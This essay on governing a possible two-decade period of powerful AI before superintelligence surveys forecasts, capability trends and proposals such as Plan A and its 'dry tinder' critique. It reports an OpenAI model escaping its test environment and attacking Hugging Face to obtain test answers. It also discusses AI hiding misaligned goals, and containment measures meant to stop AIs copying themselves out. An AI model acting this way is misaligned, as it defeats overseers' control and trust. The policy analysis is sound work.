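# Governing a Long Period of Powerful AI Before Superintelligence

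## What a long interim means and how likely it is

A *long interim* is a possible period of about two decades in which people widely use highly capable artificial intelligence (AI), but AI neither transforms civilisation nor reaches superintelligence. People would encounter AI systems at work, at school and at the tax office, but would still recognise the economy and the state. Many plans for advanced AI assume a short, decisive period instead. Two decades of ordinary use would raise different problems: misuse of capable systems, job losses, decisions handed to machines, and damage to how the public gets information and debates issues.

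### The terms

*Transformative AI* is AI that changes civilisation. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, gives three examples of where the threshold might lie: AI has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the global rate of technological progress, or could take over from humanity if it were misaligned. *Alignment* is the degree to which an AI system does what its developers or users intend. Ord chooses transformative AI as the threshold because most plans need to produce results before the world reaches it.

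*Superintelligence* is AI that far outperforms the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. A system could meet this definition without ever being used. Superintelligence could arrive through an *intelligence explosion*, which is rapid, self-reinforcing progress once AI does the research that improves AI. People who expect an intelligence explosion often speak of a *decisive moment*, a short period whose outcome settles humanity's long-run future.

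*Diffusion* is the spread of a technology, after its invention, into products, organisations and daily life. An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, so its maker cannot recall it. Governments can respond to a dangerous capability with *nonproliferation*, limiting who can obtain it, or with *resilience*, society's capacity to withstand, adapt to and recover from harm from any source. The *adaptation buffer* is the time they have to prepare between the first demonstration of a dangerous capability and its wide availability. *Delegation* means giving an AI system decisions or actions that people used to handle. Many small delegations could add up to *gradual disempowerment*, a loss of human influence over economies, states and cultures. *Accumulative risk* is the risk that smaller AI-caused harms build up until an ordinary shock causes irreversible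 collapse.

### Why theorems fall before offices change

AI systems have settled famous open problems in mathematics, while most shops, hospitals and ministries run much as they did before. Part of the explanation is that a system has to find a proof only once, and checking it takes little effort. If a system finds a valid proof in one attempt out of a hundred, three hundred independent attempts give it a 95% chance of at least one success, and a checker can pick out the valid proof. Repeated attempts don't help in the same way with managing a firm's staff or setting its strategy, because somebody would have to read all three hundred and might not recognise the good one.

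Training widens the gap because reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best where software can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is much harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction, where success is vague or slow to show. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

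AI models show a similar shortfall in ordinary professional work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six leading models tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks (standardised tests).

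So some of what looks like slow diffusion is really missing capability. The rest is slow diffusion, because even a model that could do the work needs access to the right records, has to fit into procedures written for people, and needs someone to be accountable for its mistakes. The distinction matters for forecasting because a better model can close a capability gap on the day it is released, but does much less to remove these other obstacles.

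### Three routes to a long interim

**Slow diffusion.** Organisations might take decades to rebuild their work around AI, as those who regard it as a normal technology expect. This would delay economic transformation but not superintelligence, which a laboratory could build while most firms were still adopting earlier models. Slow diffusion therefore leads to a long interim only if capability also levels off short of superintelligence, or if somebody stops the laboratories from building it.

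In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that friction will slow AI research. He says an intelligence explosion needs a closed loop in which models improve models, with each round yielding more than the last and no efficiency lost. Lambert accepts that models are becoming central to AI development but expects efficiency losses to mount.

One source of loss is that the research AI can automate is narrow. Agents are good at pushing down a single number, such as a model's error on a test set, whereas leading researchers juggle many goals at once, and a model that scores better on paper is often no more useful to the people who work with it. Another is that extra agents bring diminishing returns. Lambert uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer architecture. If a share *p* of a job can run in parallel on *n* workers, the whole job speeds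 up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*).

If *p* is 90%, a figure used only for illustration, ten agents make the work 5.3 times as fast and a hundred make it 9.2 times as fast, but the speedup never reaches ten times, however many agents are added. Lambert makes the point less formally, saying that a researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, some researchers can keep thirty or forty busy, and very few could think up three hundred tasks a day. The last friction is money and politics. Lambert considers it smaller than the others but permanent, because people will continue to decide who gets billions of dollars' worth of computing power.

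Lambert's argument supports a long interim less than it first seems to. Lambert argues against a fast takeoff and expects roughly linear progress, with "a few years" of lossy self-improvement and socially destabilising changes on the way. Lambert even allows that AI could soon pass a common bar for general intelligence, being a drop-in replacement for most remote workers. Twenty years of linear progress from today's level could easily transform the world, so a two-decade interim needs much stronger frictions than the ones Lambert describes.

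**Governments could agree to leave existing systems in use and forbid work on much stronger ones.** This is the only route that would produce a long interim on purpose. Each side would need a way to check on the other, perhaps by inspecting data centres or requiring chips to report their location. The agreement would also have to hold for two decades while better algorithms kept lowering the computing power needed to break it. Forecasters sometimes exclude this possibility. The forecasting group Sentinel put superintelligence between 2028 and 2050, with a median of 2039, assuming that no government or company deliberately slows down and no catastrophe intervenes. A real chance of an agreement would push those dates back.

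### What the trends show

The best-known measure of the pace of AI is METR's *time horizon*. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs AI agents on the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a person takes, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks rather than the model's speed, since the model usually finishes several times faster than a person.

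Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. At that rate, the horizon grows tenfold each year. If that continued, public models would reach tasks of 2,000 hours, about a working year, before the end of 2028.

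Predictions of a slowdown have not come true so far. METR's older estimate was that time horizons doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimated the newer pace at about tenfold a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computing power. In November 2026 the pace was still tenfold a year. A METR researcher wrote in *i underestimated ai capabilities again* that forecasts only a month old already felt much too conservative.

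The slope of the trend is more certain than the exact horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human completion times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. At the current pace, a factor of 2.3 amounts to little more than four months of progress. METR may also have given its harder tasks to stronger people, an untested bias that could change the doubling time.

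*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives a subtler reason for care. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, difficulty for the AI hardly rose between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them thirty. Early progress from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progress from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold gains. Above half an hour, difficulty rises almost linearly with the logarithm of the time people take, so the result gives no particular reason to expect progress to stall on longer tasks.

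There is also direct evidence about AI speeding up AI research. Anthropic gave METR's staff access to internal data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval roughly 1.3 to 3 times), that AI probably accounts for most of the speedup, and that no bottleneck it saw would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders cannot fully check these findings because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

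That weakens the friction argument but does not refute it. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) updates strongly towards AI fully automating AI research sooner than expected, but only moderately towards progress then accelerating all the way to superintelligence. A doubling of speed without a shortage of computing power refutes the strongest claims about bottlenecks, but a shortage could still slow progress later, when AI supplies far more research labour and experiments become the scarce input. Lambert's frictions could persist in that form.

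The best evidence on the other side comes from work inside the companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark extrapolations with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. The extrapolation for the best models of September 2026 is that they can complete tasks that take humans 26.7 hours, with 80% success. OpenAI's internal estimate of this horizon is about twelve minutes and Google's is about nine, so the extrapolation is 133 and 177 times as long. Comparing like models still leaves ratios of 33 and 41. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict.

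Naam takes up several objections, including that Anthropic may be far ahead and that some of the tasks may be impossible. If more than a fifth of the tasks in the companies' records were impossible, no model could reach 80% success overall. But the direction of Naam's finding agrees with METR's own warnings. METR notes that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, that its human testers have about as much context as a new hire, and that AI performance drops substantially when people grade the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

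Current trends are therefore evidence against a stall in capability. None of the measurements shows one, and even the internal figures that look poor next to the benchmarks are still rising. It is still unclear how far skill at checkable tasks carries over to other work. Anyone who expects a long interim has to argue mainly that this carryover will be limited, that new bottlenecks will appear, or that politics will slow progress.

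### What forecasters expect

Forecasts of advanced AI are hard to compare because each uses a different milestone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, reports a median forecast of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate prediction. Both dates are for when most of the panel will agree that an AI system on sale can outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour.

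Both medians are conditional on this happening before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. The typical expert therefore seems to put about 40% (half of 80%) on the milestone arriving by 2050. Multiplying medians from two questions is rough, but good enough here. By this estimate, the panel thinks a wait of more than two decades is more likely than not.

Two things weaken the panel's forecast as support for a long interim. The word "every" sets a very high bar, since a single occupation can delay the date long after AI has transformed the others. The panel's forecast on a nearer question also already looks too slow. In April and May 2026, its experts expected the best 80% time horizon to be 3.4 hours at the end of the year, and on May 8 METR published a measurement of 3.1 hours.

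Individual forecasters disagree just as widely. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in early 2025 that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly arrive by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, puts his median for the full automation of remote work at 2045. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* and one of the best-known forecasters of early arrival, has a median of 2030, and Ord's is 2038.

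| Forecaster | Milestone | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, in Forethought | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 80% interval: 2027 to after 2050 |
| Ord, in Forethought | AI that could take over if misaligned and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | 2038 | 80% interval: 3 to 100 years |
| Sentinel | AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, given no slowdown or catastrophe | 2039 | 2028 to 2050 |
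| Erdil, in Forethought | Full automation of remote work | 2045 | none stated |
| Superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute | Panel agrees that AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, given that this happens before 2100 | 2047 | none stated |
| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute | The same | 2050 | Middle half: 2039 to 2065 |

Ord's distribution implies roughly a one-in-three chance of waiting more than 20 years, until after 2046, if the waiting time is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. Counting from 2026, the median is 12 years away, and the 80% interval puts a tenth of the probability before year 3 and a tenth after year 100. A lognormal curve is defined by its median and a spread σ, and its 10th and 90th percentiles lie 1.28σ from the median on the log scale. Fitting the early end gives σ = ln(12/3)/1.28, or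 about 1.08, and a 32% chance of waiting more than 20 years. Fitting the late end gives σ = ln(100/12)/1.28, or about 1.65, and a 38% chance.

This is an illustration, not Ord's own figure, but it can be checked against Ord's estimate of about a one in five chance of transformative AI within five years. The early fit gives 21%, which is closer to that estimate than the late fit's 30%, and this supports the lower answer of 32%. Even 32% slightly overstates the chance of a long interim, because it includes futures in which a war or another disaster stops AI altogether.

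Kokotajlo considers a long interim less likely, though more likely than his reputation for short timelines suggests. He puts 24% on arrival after January 2037 and at least 10% on arrival after 2050, so his probability for arrival after 2046 must be between 10% and 24%.

Ord, Kokotajlo and the panel all made their forecasts before METR's findings of November 2026. Davidson reacted to those findings by shifting clearly towards earlier dates, which seems the right direction for anyone's forecast. Nobody can calculate how far Ord's one-in-three estimate for a long interim should fall, but one in five would be a defensible guess if no agreement to slow down comes into force. If such an agreement did come into force and held, a long interim would become the most likely outcome.

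## The case for planning around one decisive moment

If the chance of a long interim is one in five, the chance that transformative AI arrives within twenty years is about four in five. Someone who accepts those odds can reasonably put most of their effort into one short period if it would settle more than all the years before it. People who plan this way argue that there would be little time to react, that the outcome would be irreversible, and that a good outcome would solve most other problems.

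### Why a short period could outweigh the years before it

A takeover by misaligned AI would be an existential catastrophe, which Ord defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Governments can repeal a bad tax law, but nobody could reverse such a catastrophe. Kokotajlo runs the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026, he ranked the dangers of building superintelligence. He put loss of control first, then concentration of power, then a world war between countries afraid of falling behind. Lost jobs and misuse by terrorists and other weak actors came last, though these two problems would cause the most trouble in a long period before superintelligence. His order makes sense if superintelligence is near, because a society can recover from mass unemployment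 but not from a permanent loss of control.

Trial and error, the usual way of making a technology safe, may fail here. A system capable enough to notice that its goals differ from its developers' could hide the difference until it no longer had to. Kokotajlo cites a recent case of lost control in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment through previously unknown software flaws and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to find the answers to its test. Hugging Face noticed the attack, but Kokotajlo expects systems with longer-term goals, such as running a company for profit, to fail on a much larger scale.

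There might also be very little time. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) summarises the AI Futures Project's scenario of a race at nearly full speed. In early 2030, AI takes over coding, and AI research runs at five times today's pace. A year later, superintelligence has arrived and research runs 10,000 times as fast. Safety researchers together contribute only about 200 years of work. Kokotajlo thinks developers would need to halt several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps restart some training with a different design, which there isn't time for in a year of racing.

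Eli Lifland, a member of the group, estimates a 25% chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover in such a race and 72% under the slower course that the group recommends. Lifland calls these rough guesses, and colleagues' estimates for the race range from 10% (Kokotajlo) to 55% (Ryan Greenblatt). All their estimates for the slower course lie between 70% and 81%, so even Greenblatt expects it to raise the chance of avoiding takeover by at least 15 percentage points. If the race is coming, few policies on jobs or schools could do as much good. But the estimates all come from one group with a shared picture of how the race would go, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

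### When people can leave a problem to later AI

The case also rests on a hope about what follows the decisive moment. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve alignment in a decade, but finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AI researchers, thinking a hundred times as fast as people, could do it in a few years. These AIs could then work on disease, poverty and the design of better institutions. On this view, people should use their limited time now to reach aligned superintelligence and leave it the problems that can wait.

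In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse accept that people can leave some problems to later AI, but only if the important choices are still open when AI good enough to help arrives. Deferral fails if the problem arrives before that AI does, or if the best chance to act has passed by then. For example, states might agree to share the gains from AI while none of them knows who will lead, but refuse once one of them is clearly ahead.

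Under this test, the number of problems a government can defer depends on how long the wait is. If superintelligence is three years away, a government loses little by postponing pension reform, and someone who loses a job this year may need support for only a few years. If it is twenty years away and support is postponed until then, the same person would go without help for half a career. If terrorists used AI to start a pandemic in the eighth year, no later system could bring back the dead. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote about an intelligence explosion, but their test applies unchanged to a slow interim, in which far more problems fail it.

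The argument for deferral is harder to apply to alignment, because it assumes that capable AI systems will be available to help with the research. In a long interim, these systems might be good at checkable tasks but poor at judging which research directions are worth pursuing, roughly like today's models. People would then have more years to work on alignment but much less help from AI each year.

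### What four plans say about the years before superintelligence

The most restrictive of the four is a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, describes an international body that would monitor AI development, enforce a ban on large training runs and restrict research until people know how to proceed safely. Its drafters admit that the treaty would forgo useful capabilities, give up the American lead and open some paths to authoritarian abuse. The treaty could deliberately create a long period before superintelligence, but its provisions focus on stopping stronger systems and offer little guidance on living with the existing ones.

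Mutual Assured AI Malfunction is a doctrine modelled on nuclear deterrence. If one state tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and then, if necessary, with strikes on data centres. Because every state expects this, none tries. To keep the standoff stable, governments would state in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see what happens inside them. They would also track high-end chips, much as they track fissile material, to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists. Such a standoff could last for decades, but deterrence between states has little bearing on how the AI already in use affects work or public debate.

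The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that nobody should build systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. Governments would cap the computing power used to train and run AI, and would impose the strictest legal liability on systems that come close to combining all three. Companies would build powerful tools under human control instead. This proposal suits a long interim best, because Aguirre wants to stay in a world of such tools, at least until people choose otherwise. But most of its measures concern what developers may build, rather than what happens to a hospital or a newspaper that adopts the permitted tools.

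Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, asks for much less delay. It proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. One option in the AI Futures Project's tentative proposals for American regulation, which Hamamoto also summarises, would let companies automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. That wait is at least three times as long, but still short next to a twenty-year interim. Amodei's measures would make each step safer but leave the consequences of widespread use to other laws.

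### AI 2040: Plan A

One plan, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), does describe the intervening years in detail. The group offers this year-by-year scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group does not believe that people can hold off superintelligence forever, but thinks they can slow it down until the world is ready.

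The delay begins after several alarming AI incidents, when the US president proposes joint regulation and China accepts. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote a little of the scenario but is not one of its authors, explains why this is considered plausible in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). He says that Chinese leaders would share American fears of social disruption and catastrophe, and that they would gain from an enforced tie because they would be losing the race.

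Neither government trusts the other, so the deal relies on tracking chips, which few factories can make and which are hard to hide in large numbers. Companies first declare the chips they have bought and sold. Hamamoto reports that the declarations start with firms that bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, a unit based on an Nvidia chip, and within a year cover every firm with more than about 2,800. Inspectors from each country visit the other's data centres, and all new training stops while existing models keep running. Existing chips then move to licensed data centres that both sides can audit, and auditors at the factories make sure new chips go there too. Alexander says the authorities could find 98.5% of existing chips. In the scenario itself, each side becomes confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI computing power.

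Research resumes in public in 2030. Data centres that train models publish their code and methods, while those that serve customers stay private. Anthropic, Alibaba and other companies keep training and selling models, but only up to a capability ceiling, which both countries raise together and by the same amount. Publishing the methods lets dozens of firms catch up with the leaders, so no single company or president controls the best AI. Around 2035, AI matches the top human experts in every field, and the governments stop raising the ceiling.

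The pause gives researchers time to solve alignment with the help of these expert-level systems, which may not yet be trustworthy. Guards and slow network connections keep the AIs from copying themselves out of the data centres, and AIs from rival companies and countries watch one another. The authors think such containment could work on systems as clever as the best humans, though not on superintelligence. The AIs first help build more trustworthy AIs that can do research, and these then begin the main work on alignment. If they fail, the pause can continue.

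In the scenario, governments hand what Alexander calls the sovereignty layer to AIs around 2040, once people are very confident that the AIs are aligned. This layer is the final authority over decisions such as launching nuclear weapons. A president would still set policy, but an AI could refuse an order to launch missiles in a coup. An intelligence explosion follows soon afterwards. Alexander thinks that by then the world could safely wait until 2100 if the AIs needed that long.

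The authors are not especially optimistic about Plan A. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it is followed. The interviewer on Lawfare's August 2026 podcast noted that Kokotajlo had raised his estimate of the chance that governments would adopt Plan A from 15% to 18% after the Hugging Face attack. In the scenario's comparison of possible courses, every author who gave odds rated the full-speed race most likely.

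### Why Plan A lasts only a decade

Plan A argues against a long delay. Alexander gives several reasons. Arms control agreements tend to collapse. The nuclear treaty with Iran barely lasted two years, and the START treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades. A secret project running on hidden chips could reach a dangerous lead in somewhat more than ten years. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, and once a university-sized computer can train a dangerous AI, no inspector can verify a ban. A long delay would also prolong other risks, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, that aligned AI might reduce.

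*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* cites a Plan A co-author's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within its first ten years, and itself puts the risk from a covert project in Plan A at around 20%. If the yearly risk of breakdown stays constant, a deal with a 50% chance of lasting ten years has a 25% chance of lasting twenty. The risk might fall as inspectors gain experience, or rise as leaders change and hidden projects advance. Either way, a long interim that depends on an agreement is much more fragile than Plan A.

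Two variants would nevertheless aim for a longer wait. Under *Plan S*, for "shut it all down", governments stop the development of stronger AI for at least several years but leave existing models in use. Data centres switch from training models to running them, which roughly doubles the AI available to customers. Plan A says that Plan S might even be better than its own proposal, but still prefers its own because it expects a shutdown to collapse within a decade or so, with less progress on alignment to show for it. *Plan A\** reverses Plan A's approach. Governments heavily restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms improve, in the hope that scarce computing power alone will delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years.

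Plan S comes closest to the long interim. Discussing it, Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that if all AI progress stopped today, the next twenty years would still bring a change as large as the internet, because people have barely begun to explore what existing models can do. That is a fair description of a long interim, but the plan treats it mainly as a point of comparison for something much faster.

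### A slowdown with an economy that doubles every year

Plan A delays superintelligence but not transformative AI, which arrives in the early 2030s by the definitions used here. Hamamoto reports that American output in the scenario grows by about 50% in 2032, and the interview with 80,000 Hours gives a figure of about 85% for 2032 to 2033. Governments become so worried about the pace that they use tradable permits for chips and robots to limit growth to roughly one doubling a year. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a commentary on the scenario, cites a 2032 American cap of 80 million robots and a price of about $200,000 per robot permit. It predicts that the permits will cost more than that and slow growth considerably.

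The reasoning behind such growth is simple. People can build chips and robots much faster than they can raise children, so a workforce of machines could double once or twice a year. Suppose machines do a share *s* of all work, measured by its value, and their number grows by a factor *g* each year while human work stays constant. Total work then grows by

*s* × (*g* − 1).

In the scenario, machines do about 20% of the work in 2032. The commentary quotes a cap of fourfold annual growth in robots and chips. With machines doing that share of the work, growth at the cap would be 60%, close to the scenario's 50%. By 2035 machines do about 85% of the work, so doubling the robots and chips each year would give 85% growth.

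All this assumes that machines can replace people at almost everything. If people still had to do half of all tasks, and machines did the other half for nothing, output could double only once, because the human half would become the bottleneck. This is Amdahl's law again, applied to the whole economy. A long interim is by definition a period in which many such bottlenecks remain. According to Hamamoto, James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, doubts that any realistic scenario has 50% growth in a single year. Someone who shares that doubt can still expect AI to put a lot of people out of work.

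Paid work almost disappears in Plan A, and most adults live on something other than wages. In the version Kokotajlo discussed with 80,000 Hours, only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37. Hamamoto, who checked the scenario again in October 2026, has the employment rate falling from 52% in 2033 to 17% in 2038.

Under Plan A, the government pays a *citizen's dividend*, mostly out of fees for chip and robot permits. In Alexander's account, it starts at $25,000 per person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035. In the version that Hamamoto read, it starts at $45,000 in 2032 and reaches about $1 million in 2035. Plan A presents the exact numbers as uncertain. Whatever they are, the dividend depends on explosive growth, because ordinary growth could not fund anything close to it. At 3.5% a year, about today's rate, an economy takes twenty years to double, so a long interim would contain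 one doubling. Under Plan A, the economy doubles about once a year for much of the 2030s.

The scenario also depends on AI to make its politics work. Alexander anticipates the objection that democracies would not make so many good decisions in a row. In the scenario, they manage it because AI forecasters become so reliable that voters, journalists and politicians use them to judge what each policy would do. Trustworthy AI advisers then persuade people to accept changes that ordinary politics would block. In a slower interim, AI tools for public reasoning might be useful but would not have earned that kind of trust, and some people would be using AI to mislead the public.

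Plan A's protections therefore arrive together with the technology that pays for them. If an economy lost a tenth of its office jobs over ten years, its government would have neither the permit income nor the expert-level advisers. It would have to use normal tax revenue to help the people who lost their jobs, and persuade voters in the normal way.

Alexander writes that if AI brings only a few impressive innovations by the 2040s, "none of this really matters one way or the other," which comes close to conceding that the plan has nothing to offer such a world. This overlooks the outcomes between a few impressive innovations and an economy that doubles every year. AI could displace several million workers, or help someone make a pathogen, long before it doubled any economy. The plan itself would also matter, because joint control of the world's chips would cost money and restrict freedom even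 if no intelligence explosion were coming. Plan A's co-author warns that a slowdown that starts too early, or that governments run badly, can do more harm than good. It can use up political support and lead time, and leave more computing power available for a later race.

### The "dry tinder" objection

That last worry underlies the most serious criticism of Plan A. Tom Davidson's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, published by Forethought, compares the plan to a city that stops a fire outside its gates and then fills its streets with wooden buildings. Plan A holds back software while the world keeps building data centres, so if the deal collapses, the race resumes with far more computing power than before.

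In the scenario, computing power reaches about 100 times its 2030 level by 2033 and about 10,000 times by 2040. Forethought reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. On that estimate, an explosion would be about 25 times as fast in 2033 (5 × 5) and 625 times as fast in 2040 (5⁴), which Davidson rounds to 600. Kokotajlo gave Lawfare a lower estimate of about three times as fast for each tenfold increase. The difference is large by 2040, as the table shows for an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030.

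| If the deal fails in | Computing power compared with 2030 | Five times faster per tenfold increase | Three times faster per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 25 times faster: about two weeks | 9 times faster: about six weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 625 times faster: about 14 hours | 81 times faster: about four and a half days |

The extreme figures are hard to believe. Some experiments take a week no matter how many chips are available, and researchers can't run experiments all at once when they need the result of one to design the next. But Davidson's point doesn't depend on the 14-hour figure, because even six weeks would be too short for governments to negotiate a new agreement.

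Published algorithms would add to the problem of more chips. Companies in Plan A publish their new algorithms, including those that regulators forbid them to use, so a government that broke the deal could use the forbidden ones immediately. Many more countries and firms would also have enough chips to start an intelligence explosion. Each would have reason to fear that another was about to start one, and therefore a reason to act first.

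How much this matters depends on how dangerous the world would have been without Plan A. If an intelligence explosion is coming anyway and will almost certainly kill everyone, making it faster changes little. Davidson contrasts this with a world where scarce computing power would have prevented an explosion and the risk of extinction was 10%. In that world, Plan A could supply the missing chips and cause the disaster it was meant to prevent. Scarce computing power is also one of the likelier ways to get a long interim, so people who take a long interim seriously have the most reason to worry about this risk.

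Plan A anticipates this problem and proposes *mutually assured compute destruction*. Every new data centre would have a kill switch that the rival country could use. As a cruder safeguard, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada. If the deal collapsed, neither country could defend its machines, so each would destroy its own to stop the other from seizing them. Both would return to the smaller stocks of chips they had before the deal. Kokotajlo considers this less likely to start a world war than missile strikes on each other's home territory.

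Davidson doubts that it would work. Inspectors might need days to detect cheating, by which time the explosion could be over or the cheat could have smuggled out the new model. The destruction might also come too slowly, for instance if the cheat had secretly disabled the switches or flown in troops. The biggest doubt is whether leaders would go through with it. Fear of retaliation deters nuclear attacks, but here it would deter a government from destroying a cheat's data centres, because the government would lose its own in return. To stop the cheat from soon rebuilding, the government would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by the late 2030s means most of the physical economy.

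Davidson suggests that one possible fix is to let highly reliable AI systems bomb a treaty-breaking country's data centres without human approval. That would make the threat more credible, but it would also hand AI one of the gravest decisions well before Plan A expects it to deserve such trust.

The other remedy is to reverse the plan by no longer building chips and factories and letting capability rise slowly through better software. Plan A gives good reasons for preferring hardware. Inspectors can guard a data centre, but nobody can recover an algorithm once it leaks. Plentiful computing power would also let companies use safer but less efficient methods. For example, they could keep models that reason in readable text and ban those that reason in internal codes nobody can follow.

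Davidson leans towards software first because that choice is easier to reverse. A government that starts with few chips can build more later, but scrapping a large stock will be very hard. This seems the better argument for anyone unsure when transformative AI will arrive. It is weaker if algorithms spread quickly to secret projects, and nobody yet knows how well governments could prevent that.

Davidson also worries about the balance of power. Public algorithms and new data centres would bring China nearly level with the United States. Going back to the old stocks of chips would restore the American hardware lead to about ten to one, but China would keep everything it had learned. Davidson still thinks that Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it raises the risk of Chinese dominance, and calls its basic logic sound.

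### What the plans leave unspecified for a slower interim

All these plans could still be right about the decisive moment. If transformative AI takes twenty years or more, however, governments would need answers to questions that the plans leave open:

- What evidence would justify an international deal if no dramatic incident forces one? Plan A's president acts after a run of emergencies, and a slow interim might bring only a steady accumulation of smaller harms.
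- Who would keep inspections going for two decades, and on what terms would governments renew them? One of Plan A's authors gives an international slowdown only even odds of surviving ten years in good order.
- How would chip controls deal with ordinary computers? *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that Plan A would require permits or redesigned chips if production of consumer hardware were heading for about twice its current level. Twenty years of normal growth could be enough to reach that.
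- How would a government support people who lose their work while output grows by 3% or 4% a year and permits bring in little money?
- What should it do about dangerous models that anyone can already download? Limits on new training do not remove them, and misuse by weak actors ranks last among Kokotajlo's five problems.
- Which decisions may a ministry, bank or army hand to AI that is useful but sometimes wrong, and how would it take them back? Plan A describes the handover of sovereignty in 2040 to fully aligned systems, but gives no comparable rules for the many smaller handovers before it.
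- How would voters tell good AI advice from bad before any AI adviser has a long record of being right?
- What would happen to the computing power that builds up when there is no deal? Commercial demand could pile up as much dry tinder as a treaty, without any kill switches.
- How would alignment research advance without billions of expert-level AI researchers, and what result would be good enough to end the wait?

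## The case for treating AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think AI policy should mostly be about questions like these. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which both took decades to change society profoundly.

Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to describe how AI reaches society. They accept that its capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but expect the effects to be slow. They don't give a date for transformative AI, but they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. They said so in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement with three of the people behind *AI 2027* that Asterisk published in November 2025.

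### Why large effects would take decades

In this argument, AI progress happens in stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, and companies turn it into products, such as a code editor. People and firms then start to use the products, and eventually rebuild their habits, workflows and rules around them. A sudden breakthrough in methods may not speed up the later stages much.

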